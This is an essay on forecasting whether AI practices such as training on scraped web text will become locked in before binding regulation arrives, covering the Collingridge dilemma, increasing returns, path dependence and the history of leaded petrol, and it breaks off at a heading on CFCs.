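# Forecasting which AI practices will be locked in before regulation arrives

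## What it means for a practice to be locked in before rules arrive

New technologies often spread before any law deals with them, and some uses become so common that the law, when it comes, leaves them almost unchanged. One practice in artificial intelligence that may be locked in this way is training on scraped text. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use automated software to copy the text of public web pages, then adjust a model's internal parameters until it predicts that text well. Copyright covers much of what they copy. A forecaster would ask whether developers will do anything differently once a US court or Congress sets a rule about the copying.

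*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) found that, as of 5 November 2026, US law had not settled whether AI training is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office said that some training might qualify and some might not. Two trial judges ruled on the question the next month, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but each ruling dealt only with the facts of its own case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld a judgment for the information company Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Ross, a start-up that no longer existed by then, had trained a competing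 legal research tool on the headnotes of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

The implications of that judgment for chatbots are in dispute. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads it as a warning to developers, though he writes for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners. The judges explicitly said that the case did not concern generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text or images (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

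A practice is a repeated way of building, releasing or using AI that a rule could permit, restrict or ban. A binding rule is a law, regulation, court ruling or regulator's order that someone can enforce against those who follow the practice. A regulatory gap exists while people follow a practice and no binding rule aimed at it applies. The practice is locked in if it continues largely unchanged after a binding rule applies, or if the rule exempts it because it is already widespread.

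### Too early to know, too late to change

The worry that rules will arrive too late to change a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave it its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage that most later writers rely on when they discuss the Collingridge dilemma. Society can still steer a technology in its early stages, but nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". By then, firms and users have built their affairs around the technology, so society has less power to steer it.

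Web scraping fits the pattern fairly well. When small laboratories copied web pages for language research, a rule requiring permission would have been easy to follow, but hardly anyone had a reason to propose one. Now writers and publishers can point to products that compete with them, and the same rule would apply to some of the most valuable companies in the world.

The dilemma does not make it certain that every widespread practice will outlast its regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension between knowledge and control was nearly everywhere but seldom prevented effective control. Regulators usually started late and usually caught up. The article attributes much of this to familiar mechanisms of harm. A new factory process may emit a well-known pollutant,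 so regulators know what to measure long before they understand the process. Control was hardest where the mechanism of harm was itself new, where the harm depended on how people reacted to the technology, and where the technology was a broad and poorly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI fits the last description better than most technologies, which is a reason to expect more lock-in among AI practices than the environmental record alone would suggest.

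Collingridge did not think the position was hopeless, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, so that society never depends on one, and managing entrenchment as it builds up. Lock-in is less likely where someone has applied any of these remedies.

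Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, makes a separate complaint about speed, which he calls the pacing problem. He told ASU News that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). His fuller account, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), adds that legal institutions are if anything slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock and courts moving very slowly. He expects some problems to stay under outdated rules and others to get no meaningful oversight.

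*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example from the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress scaled the duties of polluted areas to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the scale of duties no longer made sense. The book also cites experts in several fields who judge that law is struggling to keep up. This is decent evidence that the problem exists, but little evidence of how common it is, since examples picked because the law fell behind cannot show how often it keeps pace. A forecaster needs delays measured across many cases.

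Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem can occur separately, though people often conflate them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the pacing problem makes the dilemma worse for AI, which seems right. But a parliament that could pass a law in a month would still have to guess at the harms of a year-old technology, while another might understand the harms perfectly and need ten years to agree on a bill. For forecasting, the dilemma bears on the reversal cost, which is the burden on users, firms and the state of ending a practice at a given date, and the pacing problem bears on when a binding rule will apply. Lock-in becomes likely when, before the rule applies, the reversal cost rises above what lawmakers will accept.

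### A test for lock-in

The term could mislead, because writers on humanity's long-term future use "lock-in" to mean that some feature of civilisation, such as a political order or a set of values, stays fixed for centuries, millennia or longer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), for instance, addresses the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over very long periods. Regulatory lock-in lasts years or decades, so forecasters will probably live to see whether they were right, and a later government can undo it if it is willing to pay for the change.

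To test for lock-in, a forecaster specifies four things in advance: the practice, the jurisdiction, the event that will count as a binding rule, and the date of review. Each choice affects the probability. Training on scraped text and training on pirated books are different practices, and one may be more likely to be locked in than the other. A rule in one country may not affect developers elsewhere. If a single trial judgment counts as the binding rule, the rule may come soon but bind almost nobody, whereas a Supreme Court decision may not come for many years. A review the day after the rule takes effect would come before developers had time to comply.

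Voluntary pledges do not count as lock-in, however public they are. In a chapter of Marchant and colleagues' volume, Brian Rappert found that codes of conduct for scientists mostly described what practitioners were already doing, though drafting them did get people talking about the risks. A pledge that describes existing conduct cannot show whether that conduct would survive a rule against it.

On the review date the forecaster sorts what has happened into one of three outcomes:

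- **Removed.** The people who followed the practice have stopped.
- **Continued under real conditions.** They carry on, but the rule has changed what they do or what they pay.
- **Continued unchanged or exempt.** They carry on much as before, because the rule fails against them or contains an exemption for them. Such an exemption may take the form of grandfathering, a clause that spares products or conduct already in place when a rule takes effect.

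A practice is locked in only if it is "continued unchanged or exempt"; continuing in some form is not enough. According to the UCLA article, industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road first and cleaned them up afterwards. Driving and the petrol engine survived regulation, but the cars had to change, so the practice of running them continued under real conditions and was not locked in. The hard cases are those where a rule sets a condition that changes almost nothing. Suppose a rule let developers keep scraping provided they published a sentence saying they did it. Every developer would comply, and the copying would be the same as before. It is sensible to count this as lock-in, because what matters is the conduct and its cost, not the paperwork.

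If no binding rule has applied by the review date, none of the three outcomes has occurred and the regulatory gap is still open. A practice in a long gap looks locked in, and it may be, but its persistence without a rule is not evidence of how it would fare under one.

### One question, written two ways

The question "Will scraping be entrenched?" is too vague to make a useful forecast. Suppose that by the end of 2031 an appeals court has ruled against one developer, three others have bought licences from large news publishers, and all four still scrape millions of small sites without asking. One reader would answer yes, because the scraping continues. Another would answer no, because developers now pay for some of what they use. A third would say that 2031 is too early to judge. All three have the facts right, but the question doesn't define "entrenched" or set a date, so it can't settle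 their disagreement. No forecast based on it could turn out wrong, so the forecast would convey very little.

A version that someone could score runs as follows.

*On 31 December 2031, what will have become of the training of text-generating AI models on scraped web pages in the United States?*

1. The practice is copying text from public web pages with automated software and training a generative model on it, whether or not the owners of the pages agreed.
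2. The binding rule is a federal statute, or a judgment of a federal appeals court or the Supreme Court, that obliges the developer of a generative model to stop this training, get permission, pay, or leave out pages whose owners object. It must take effect between the opening of the question and 31 December 2030, and still be in force on the review date. Trial court judgments, private settlements and company policies do not count, and neither does the Third Circuit's 2026 judgment against Ross.
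3. The developers who count are the five whose text-generating models have the most US users in the month when the rule takes effect, according to a ranking that the question names when it opens.
4. The evidence is court filings, official reports, the developers' own statements about training data, and news reporting. Three judges, also named at the opening, decide by majority.
5. The judges take the answers in this order. "No rule" applies if no qualifying rule is in force. "Removed" applies if at least four of the five developers have stopped training new models on scraped pages. "Continued under real conditions" applies if at least four have either stopped or, in order to comply, begun paying for pages or leaving out those whose owners object. In every other case the answer is "continued unchanged or exempt".

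Each clause is there to prevent a dispute. The Ross judgment needs a mention because someone would otherwise claim that the rule had already arrived. The year between the last possible rule and the review gives developers time to comply. A ruling that training is fair use counts as "no rule" because it puts no enforceable duty on developers. It does not count as lock-in, though some would call it that because the copying continues. A court may allow a practice simply because the law favours it, and mixing those cases with ones where a rule came too late would make the forecast a poor measure of lateness.

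Other choices are more arguable. An appeals court's judgment binds only the federal courts in its own region. A stricter author would wait for the Supreme Court, but that would make "no rule" much more likely. The question also records what happened after the rule, not whether the rule caused it. If developers stopped using web text because text written by other models worked better, the question's judges would still have to answer "removed".

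Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives "no rule" 50%, "removed" 5%, "continued under real conditions" 25% and "continued unchanged or exempt" 20%. The chance of lock-in by the review date is then 20%, but the chance of lock-in if a rule comes is 20 out of the remaining 50, or 40%. Either figure can answer the question of how likely lock-in is, so people who confuse the two may seem to disagree when they don't. One common way to score the forecast is the Brier score, which takes each outcome, squares the gap between its probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the rest), and adds up the squares, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If lock-in occurs, this forecaster scores about 0.96. A rival who had put 40% on lock-in and 30% on "no rule", with the other two figures the same, would do better, with a score of about 0.52.

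### What exactly persists

The question above is about conduct, specifically whether developers keep scraping and training. Two other things can also outlast a rule, and one of the three may do so even if the others don't.

Copies already made are the clearest case of lock-in. A developer can stop scraping tomorrow and still hold the text it collected and the models it trained on that text. A rule might end the scraping without covering what was already collected. According to EconoTimes, the judge in *Bartz* drew a similar line by analysing the use of books for training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even an order to delete would reach only the copies that the authorities could find. The UCLA article's caveat to its hopeful record applies here, because it counts late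 control as success only if the damage in the meantime was reversible.

A practice can also be locked in through dependence. People build jobs, companies and habits on it, and they may still need what it supplied after the conduct has stopped. For example, a court could forbid scraping while millions of users went on relying on chatbots trained before the ban. Dependence matters mostly for the next round of rules, because those users would probably object to any proposal to take the chatbots away. A forecasting question about lock-in should specify which kind it means. An exemption for existing models would count as lock-in if the question is about copies, but it would not determine the answer if the question is about conduct.

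Persistence is not necessarily bad. The UCLA article notes that the main effects of an innovation are usually benefits, which is why people adopt it. The benefits tend to come at once and to identifiable people, while the harms tend to come later and to be spread widely, so an early count of who gains and who loses will usually make the practice look better than it is. A practice may also persist because people came to know it better and decided that they wanted it. In vitro fertilisation struck many people at first as unnatural and dangerous, and governments have since required health insurers to cover it. A forecast of lock-in therefore covers only whether a practice will persist, and whether its persistence does harm is a separate judgment. Forecasters who merge the two will tend to give high probabilities to whatever they dislike.

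### Whether there is a gap at all

Some lawyers would reject the whole inquiry on the grounds that copyright, contract, fraud, negligence and discrimination law have applied to AI developers from the start. There is good evidence for this view. The Third Circuit itself described the Ross dispute as an ordinary copyright case, as reported in Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of law and technological change from railways to the internet, Bennett Moses (2007) retells a story by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. She agrees that most new devices are like the churn and need no law of their own, as was true of the electric can opener.

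People still complain that law lags, she argues, because new technology raises four different kinds of legal problem. In each, a gap can remain even where general law exists.

Society sometimes needs a special law because a technology makes possible something older rules never had to cover. Publishing a model's parameters for anyone to run is probably an example, since older law has few close parallels.

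More often the law is uncertain. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. The trial court treated the embryos as children and ruled according to their best interests. An appeals court gave the former spouses joint control. The state's Supreme Court held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the couple's interests against each other. General law applied throughout, but nobody could have known beforehand what it required. The same is largely true of scraping data to train generative models.

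Old rules can also cover too much or too little. American courts in the 1840s had reasons for making railway workers bear the risk of injury on the job. Power brakes and automatic couplers later put the companies in control of safety, but the old rule gave them little reason to pay for it. Only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes, and Congress had to intervene in 1893.

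Rules also become obsolete. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 secured payment for copyright owners when people made digital copies, which were then made on tape. Copying later moved to the internet, and the Act stayed in force but applied to little of the copying people did.

A forecaster can use these distinctions to decide how to treat the objection in a given case. Where existing law plainly covers a practice, as forgery law covers forging a signature with an image generator, the objectors are right that there is no gap, and only enforcement is uncertain. If people do it on a large scale anyway and nobody stops them, the practice is locked in, in a sense, but not because rules came late. Where the law is uncertain, the gap closes on the day a court or regulator applies the general rule to the practice in a way that others must follow, and the question's definition of a binding rule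 must include that event. Badly aimed and obsolete rules do not close the gap, because nobody can use them against the practice, and a forecaster who counts them will date the rule years too early.

A rule on scraping could arrive soon. Law360 reports that copyright lawyers expect the pending generative AI cases to test the Third Circuit's reasoning almost immediately. If one of those cases ends in an appeals court judgment against a developer, the period without a rule will end, and the five largest developers' behavior over the following year or more will show whether scraping was locked in.

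## How a practice becomes hard to reverse

While no rule applies to scraping, developers keep building on it and their customers, investors and lawyers adjust to it, so it becomes harder to reverse. This can happen for several reasons. A determined government could undo some of them in a year, while others are close to permanent. Most leave traces that an outsider can measure.

### Returns that rise with adoption

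Many technologies become more useful to each user as more people adopt them, because users learn to run them better, suppliers improve them, and compatible products appear. The economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gave the full model of how this affects the choice between rival technologies. His 1989 article based on that model has drawn over 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

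In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. The payoff has a fixed part, which reflects the person's taste, and a part that grows with the number of people who already use the technology. Half of the people naturally prefer A and the other half prefer B.

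Take someone who prefers B. Let a and b be the fixed parts of the payoffs from A and B, with b larger than a, and let s be the gain from each extra user. If N people already use A and M people use B, this person gets a + sN from A and b + sM from B. A pays more when

a + sN > b + sM, which rearranges to N − M > (b − a) / s.

The left side is A's lead in users. If the preference for B is worth 4 and each extra user adds 0.1, someone who prefers B switches to A once A's lead exceeds 40 users. People who prefer A likewise switch to B once B's lead passes their own threshold.

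As long as A's lead lies between the two thresholds, each new user chooses the technology they prefer. The lead goes up by one whenever an A-lover arrives and down by one whenever a B-lover does, so it wanders like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Eventually it crosses one of the thresholds. Both groups then choose the leading technology, so the gap grows with every choice, the other technology gets no new users, and the market is locked in.

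The winner therefore depends on the order in which people happen to arrive, and their tastes only set the odds. Suppose A-lovers defect once B leads by 20, while B-lovers hold out until A leads by 40. By the theory of random walks, A's chance of winning is then 20 / (20 + 40), or one in three. An observer who knew everybody's tastes and payoffs could work out that figure and predict that one technology would take the whole market. To name the winner, the observer would also need to know the order in which people's old machines would break. Arthur suspects that this limits economic forecasting in general, because rising returns can amplify events too small for any model to include.

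A forecaster who watches the lead can forecast more accurately than one who forecasts at the start. Both groups in the table below have a threshold of 40.

| A's lead in users | Chance that A takes the market | Extra payoff a B-lover gets from choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −4 |
| 20 | 74% | −2 |
| 40 | 99% | 0 |
| 100 | 100% | 6 |
| 200 | 100% | 16 |

Once A has won, the last column also gives the tax on A that would make new B-lovers choose B again. The tax is 6 when A leads by 100 adopters and 16 when it leads by 200. A modest subsidy for B could decide the contest while the lead is small but would do nothing later, which is why Arthur calls timing "all-important" in such markets. In this example, an average of about 1,700 people choose before A or B wins. The model counts adopters rather than months, so faster adoption leaves lawmakers less time.

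Arthur's result applies to mild incentives, not bans. One of his examples is an island where drivers settle by chance on one side of the road. Small rewards would not persuade any single driver to change sides, but a government could order everyone to change on the same day. Rising returns explain why mild rules fail against a widespread practice. They do not show that a strict rule would fail, only that passing it would place a heavy burden on many people at once.

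For scraping, A would be copying public pages without asking and B would be training on licensed text. Returns to A rise if each developer who copies adds to the shared tools and archives, and makes it harder for others to compete with a smaller licensed collection. Defections would be the sign of rising returns, such as a developer that had advertised its licensed data going back to scraping. Steady shares for both would suggest that returns have levelled off. Arthur allows for this, and cites two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

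### Investment that fits only one practice

More than half of the world's railway route length has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. This gauge comes from the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson learned his trade. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, and none of the original equipment is still running, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence*. The gauge survives because track and wheels wear out at different times, so a railway always replaces one with something that fits the other. Spain would gain from switching to its neighbours' gauge, but the conversion, estimated at $5 billion, has been too expensive.

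The economic historian Paul David named three conditions that together lock in a choice: parts that have to fit one another, returns that rise with scale, and investments that are hard to undo. Puffert adds that durable equipment alone does little to lock it in, because the equipment's effect ends when it wears out.

A forecaster should count the spending that would lose its value if the practice ended. Much of the money going into AI would keep its value if any one practice ended. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental harm, and cites a projection that world data-centre demand will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. Those data centres commit their owners to running AI on a large scale, but not to scraping, since the same chips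 can train on licensed text. A scraping ban would take value from the collected text, the software that gathers and cleans it, and possibly the models trained on it. Total AI spending would therefore be a misleading indicator of how hard scraping is to reverse, though a good one for data centres.

### Copies, habits and lost skills

No one can recall an open-weight model once thousands of strangers have copied its file, whereas Spain could still pay to convert its railways to standard gauge. Download counts, the number of independent sites hosting the file, and the number of modified versions all measure how widely a model has spread. A regulator might still trace a file held by ten known firms. Rules can also restrict what companies do openly with their copies, so commercial use is easier to reverse than possession.

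Habits form more slowly and can be broken, but each person has to make the effort separately. David's best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged its keys in the early 1870s, partly to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. According to David, it beat its rivals because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned on them too. The jamming problem soon disappeared, but by then changing the layout would have meant retraining the typists.

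AI may have a stronger effect of this kind, because people who hand over a task can lose the ability to do it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to people who delegate their work to AI. The payoff from delegating, when n people do it, becomes

U(n) = P(n) / C + rn

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the gain from doing as others do. In Arthur's version the first term is a constant. Hila lets quality change with adoption, and expects it to fall beyond some critical number of users, as undetected errors spread and people become worse at judging the output. Workers who would rather check everything then face a version of the B-lover's problem. Once most of their colleagues accept AI output unread and produce more, careful workers fall behind, and many of them give in. Hila calls the result delegation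 lock-in.

Whether the model produces this result depends on its parameter values. Suppose C is 0.5 and r is 0.01. If each new user lowers quality by 0.004, everyone loses 0.008 through the first term and gains 0.01 through the second, so delegating becomes more attractive while the work gets worse. If the drop is 0.006, the payoff falls. Hila does not estimate these quantities, and also describes an outcome in which a lasting minority of careful users prevents full lock-in.

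The formula also leaves out the benefit of working unaided, which a person would compare with the benefit of delegating when deciding whether to stop. Lost skill lowers both, so delegation could persist even after its own benefit began to fall. Testing how well people do the work, or check it, without the AI would settle the matter, and an employer could do this every year. Evidence that unaided performance was falling would raise the estimated odds of lock-in more than any count of users.

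### How an industry becomes a constituency

Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, compares regulating a new industry to a race. His *Regulating AI* (2025) assumes that society learns what a technology does mostly by using it, so lawmakers who want to understand the harms must let the industry grow. As it grows, the industry gains the political means to resist regulation. By the time lawmakers know which rule would be best, they may be unable to pass it. This gives Collingridge's dilemma a specific political cause.

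According to Callander, an interest group's strength depends on how many voters work for its firms and their suppliers, how much the public sympathises with its message, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes them count. Each factor can be estimated from data such as payroll by electoral district, polls about the industry, campaign donations, and the location of offices and data centres. Market value alone is a poor guide to this strength because firms differ in how well they turn wealth into votes. The crypto industry did so quickly, becoming the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle.

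Callander also argues that politics can lock in a technology's path. The first firms in a market usually gain political influence first, and if a newcomer threatens them with a different approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers who foresee this compete using something close to the established approach, so alternatives go unexplored. Lock-in through learning at least leaves people with a technology they have learned to use well, but Callander sees no such benefit in political lock-in, which he thinks only protects firms' profits.

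Callander's argument is theoretical, and crypto is its main example. The donations are evidence that a young industry can use money to enter politics quickly, but Callander does not trace what the money changed. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, adds that governments compete through their AI rules, and that companies exploit this competition and sometimes try to capture the rules. A threat to move abroad may therefore give a company some of the same influence as a donation.

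Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson in holding that the strength of organised groups on each side predicts a political outcome better than opinion polls do. A forecaster who counts only the industry's strength will therefore overestimate lock-in. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines workers and firms that depend on AI forming a bloc to defend it, but expects the people it displaces to organise too. He notes that many of them are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than earlier displaced workers did, and cites the American screenwriters' demands for rules on AI in 2023. Scraping already faces organised opposition from publishers and groups such as the Copyright Alliance. A practice that does a little harm to each of a hundred million users has few organised opponents, so it should be more likely to survive.

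### Expectations that end in exemptions

People also come to rely on current law, or on what they believe it to be. David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that institutions last partly because people share expectations. Past experience teaches people what others will do, which lets them coordinate without anyone in charge. When some people plan as if a practice is permitted, they give others a reason to do the same, even if no court has approved it.

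Lawmakers often exempt existing practices from new rules, which is known as grandfathering. Firms that invested while a practice was lawful, or at least unpunished, can argue that a proposed rule would destroy investments made in good faith, and ask for compensation or an exemption. Lawmakers have good reason to grant an exemption, because it costs the treasury nothing and removes the best-organised opponents. The exempt firms will then defend the exemption, which newcomers cannot get. The European Union's AI Act has a clause of this kind for certain systems already on the market.

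Britain's coal wagons show how long such rights can last. In the nineteenth century many collieries owned their own small wagons, and regulators required the railways to carry even antiquated ones at set rates or pay the owners heavy compensation. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries. The wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and soon disappeared after that.

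An exemption for existing objects fades as they wear out or become obsolete. A steel wagon lasts for decades, while an AI developer may replace a model within a year, so an exemption for existing models would soon lose much of its effect unless lawmakers let developers update an old model indefinitely and keep the exemption. An exemption for conduct, such as continuing to use a dataset collected before a certain date, has no natural end. Signs of settled expectations about a practice include contracts and insurance policies that treat it as lawful, official guidance that assumes it, and draft bills with a cut-off date. Announcing the cut-off early can also set off a rush to qualify before it.

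### How often could anyone have done better?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued for decades that lock-in theorists prove much less than they appear to. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three claims. The weakest is that past choices affect present ones, which is true of any economy with durable goods and is not necessarily harmful. A stronger claim is that people made a choice they later regretted but could not have known better at the time. The strongest is that people knew of a better outcome and could have reached it, but didn't. Only this last kind of lock-in is a mistake that someone could have remedied, and Liebowitz and Margolis find it very hard to document.

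Liebowitz and Margolis also question the logic of Arthur's argument. In one of his examples, technology A gives the first user a payoff of 10 and the ninety-first user 19, while B gives the first user 4 and the ninety-first 31. Each user chooses A because its payoff is higher at the time, and together they end up worse off than if they had all chosen B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a firm that owned B could profit by selling it below cost to the first users and raising the price later. If nobody finds it worthwhile to arrange the switch, perhaps the switch would cost more than it would gain.

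The keyboard became the test case for lock-in. David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak layout, introduced in the 1930s, recovered the cost within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In the better experiments, Dvorak was about 2 to 6 percent faster, which was not enough to recover the cost of retraining.

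Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, defends part of David's account. He argues that an advantage of a few percent would normally be enough for a product to beat its rivals, so something must have held Dvorak back. He also tested the story that Sholes's team put all the letters of "typewriter" in one row to help salesmen show off the machine. A random layout would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of putting all seven letters in the top row. In his analysis, the layout was close to the best available solution to jamming. This is good evidence that a temporary problem in 1873 shaped the keyboards people use now. It is little help in judging whether the world would gain from switching today, and Puffert, who sympathises with David, concedes that the case against switching still seems sound.

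David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replies more broadly that the sceptics' argument is circular, since they infer that no better outcome was available from the fact that nobody had moved to one. He also asks why the burden of proof should fall on those who doubt that markets reach the best result. He thinks that to establish path dependence, one need only show that several stable paths were open and that whatever selected one of them gave little weight to the consequences that matter to us now.

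The charge of circularity seems fair, but it doesn't establish how common harmful lock-in is. The coal wagons are probably the best candidate for a harmful case, because replacing them was expensive largely because of rules that Parliament could have changed. Puffert notes that even in that case, nobody has worked out whether changing the rules would have saved more than it cost.

Much of this dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because a practice can be locked in without being a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis's evidence also comes mainly from markets, and they acknowledge that "in nonmarket contexts less is known" (Margolis and Liebowitz 1998). Lawmakers' decisions about whether to ban a practice are made in such a context.

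If ending a practice would bring large gains to people who can pay for the change or organise it, a forecaster should expect someone to try, and should lower the probability of lock-in. Such efforts work least well when the harm falls on outsiders. For example, a firm that owned a safer way of training models could not recoup its early losses from strangers who never knew they had been at risk.

### Early rules can become entrenched too

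Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues against regulating early, although the mechanisms above might seem to favour acting before a practice becomes harder to reverse. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he sees a recurring cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, from the printing press through elevators and comic books to ChatGPT. In his account, legislators write rules for a technology before they understand it, and the best-organised companies help to shape the text. The rules define the technology as it exists at the time. Agencies then find it so slow and legally risky to revise them that they stop trying, and the old definitions stay in force. He would leave most problems to general law on fraud, injury and contract, which courts apply case by case.

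History partly supports Jedlička, who cites the British Gauge Act of 1846. Parliament used it to settle a dispute between rival railway gauges in favour of Stephenson's, which is still the standard. But the Act applied to new lines, and the Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge until 1892, nearly half a century later. The protection that kept the coal wagons running was also an early rule, and it was reasonable when regulators introduced it.

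The claim that early rules protect incumbents is harder to judge, because late ones may protect them more. Dickinson and Callander both draw on Olson's account of organised interests, and both expect large firms to bend the rules in their favour. But Callander thinks each year of delay makes the industry stronger, while Dickinson thinks acting early commits lawmakers to guesses. Both can be right, and which effect matters more depends on whether lawmakers are learning faster than the industry is gaining influence, which neither author measures.

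Leaving the matter to the courts does not prevent entrenchment either. Judges made the old American rule on railway workers' injuries as general law, and it persisted until Congress stepped in. Neither Dickinson's cases of overreaction nor Marchant's cases of delay can show how common those problems are. Dickinson counts more than 150 federal AI bills in the Congress of 2023–24, but hardly any became law, so in the United States, at least, hasty federal legislation has so far been proposed more often than enacted.

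His argument does give forecasters features of a rule to check as soon as it passes. A practice is more likely to continue if the rule defines it by one technical design, because developers can carry on by changing the design. It is also more likely to continue if the largest developers helped write the rule and publicly support it, because they are unlikely to back a rule that would make them stop. An expiry date or compulsory review makes the practice less likely to continue, because it forces lawmakers to reopen the question without anyone having to fight to get it on the agenda.

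## Past technologies: which practices survived regulation and which did not

Governments removed lead from road fuel even though drivers, refiners and carmakers had all adapted to leaded petrol and a rich industry had defended it for half a century. High-frequency trading involves far fewer people, yet it has outlasted several sets of rules. Lock-in is evidently stronger in some settings than in others, and older technologies give some idea of when it fails. For each technology, a forecaster needs to know when use spread, when somebody first knew of the harm, when a binding rule arrived, and what became of the practice.

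### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States in 1923. By the mid-1930s at least 70 percent of American petrol contained it, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service about lead dust from leaded petrol on busy streets, and by 1925 about a dozen workers at the plants making the lead additive had died. New York State banned the fuel, and the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, halted sales while an expert committee investigated. After a seven-month study of 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, the committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for longer studies, and sales resumed. When the Public Health Service recommended a limit on the additive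 in 1926, Ethyl accepted it at once, which removed the pressure for a binding one. For the next 40 years industry paid for all the research. The physiologist Yandell Henderson had correctly predicted in 1925 that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed the harm.

Binding rules on leaded petrol came in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit the converters. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told petrol stations in 1972 to offer a lead-free pump, and announced limits on lead in petrol the next year. According to an account from the Oxford Lead Symposium, the agency also cited health because it feared that someone would invent a converter that tolerated lead.

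New Zealand took until 1996. Wilson and Horrocks (2008), in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, trace the delay through official archives:

- **1974.** A government advisory body calls for less lead in petrol. New Zealand's level, 0.84 grams a litre, is the highest in the world.
- **1981.** The Toxic Substances Board asks for lead to go as soon as practicable.
- **1983.** The Ministry of Energy advises waiting until a survey of the population's blood shows a need. Associated Octel, the British company that supplies the additive, agrees.
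- **1984.** A new Labour government promises unleaded petrol from 1986, once the country's only refinery has finished expanding.
- **1987.** Regular petrol loses its lead. High-octane petrol keeps it.
- **1995.** Octel runs newspaper advertisements linking unleaded petrol to cancer.
- **1996.** Sales of leaded petrol end on 30 September.

In the early 1980s, while the argument continued, the refinery's owners added to the cost of reversal by choosing, in consultation with the government, equipment that limited how much unleaded petrol the refinery could make. Studies published from 1988 linked lead to worse behaviour and school results among New Zealand children, but Wilson and Horrocks conclude that engineering and cost decided the final date, because new engines needed unleaded fuel. Horrocks had done paid work on the issue for Friends of the Earth, so their emphasis on Octel's lobbying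 deserves some caution, though the dates do not depend on it.

In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and lead from old exhaust remains in the soil. Under the three-way test, leaded road fuel still counts as "removed", about a century after it was first sold.

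### CFCs

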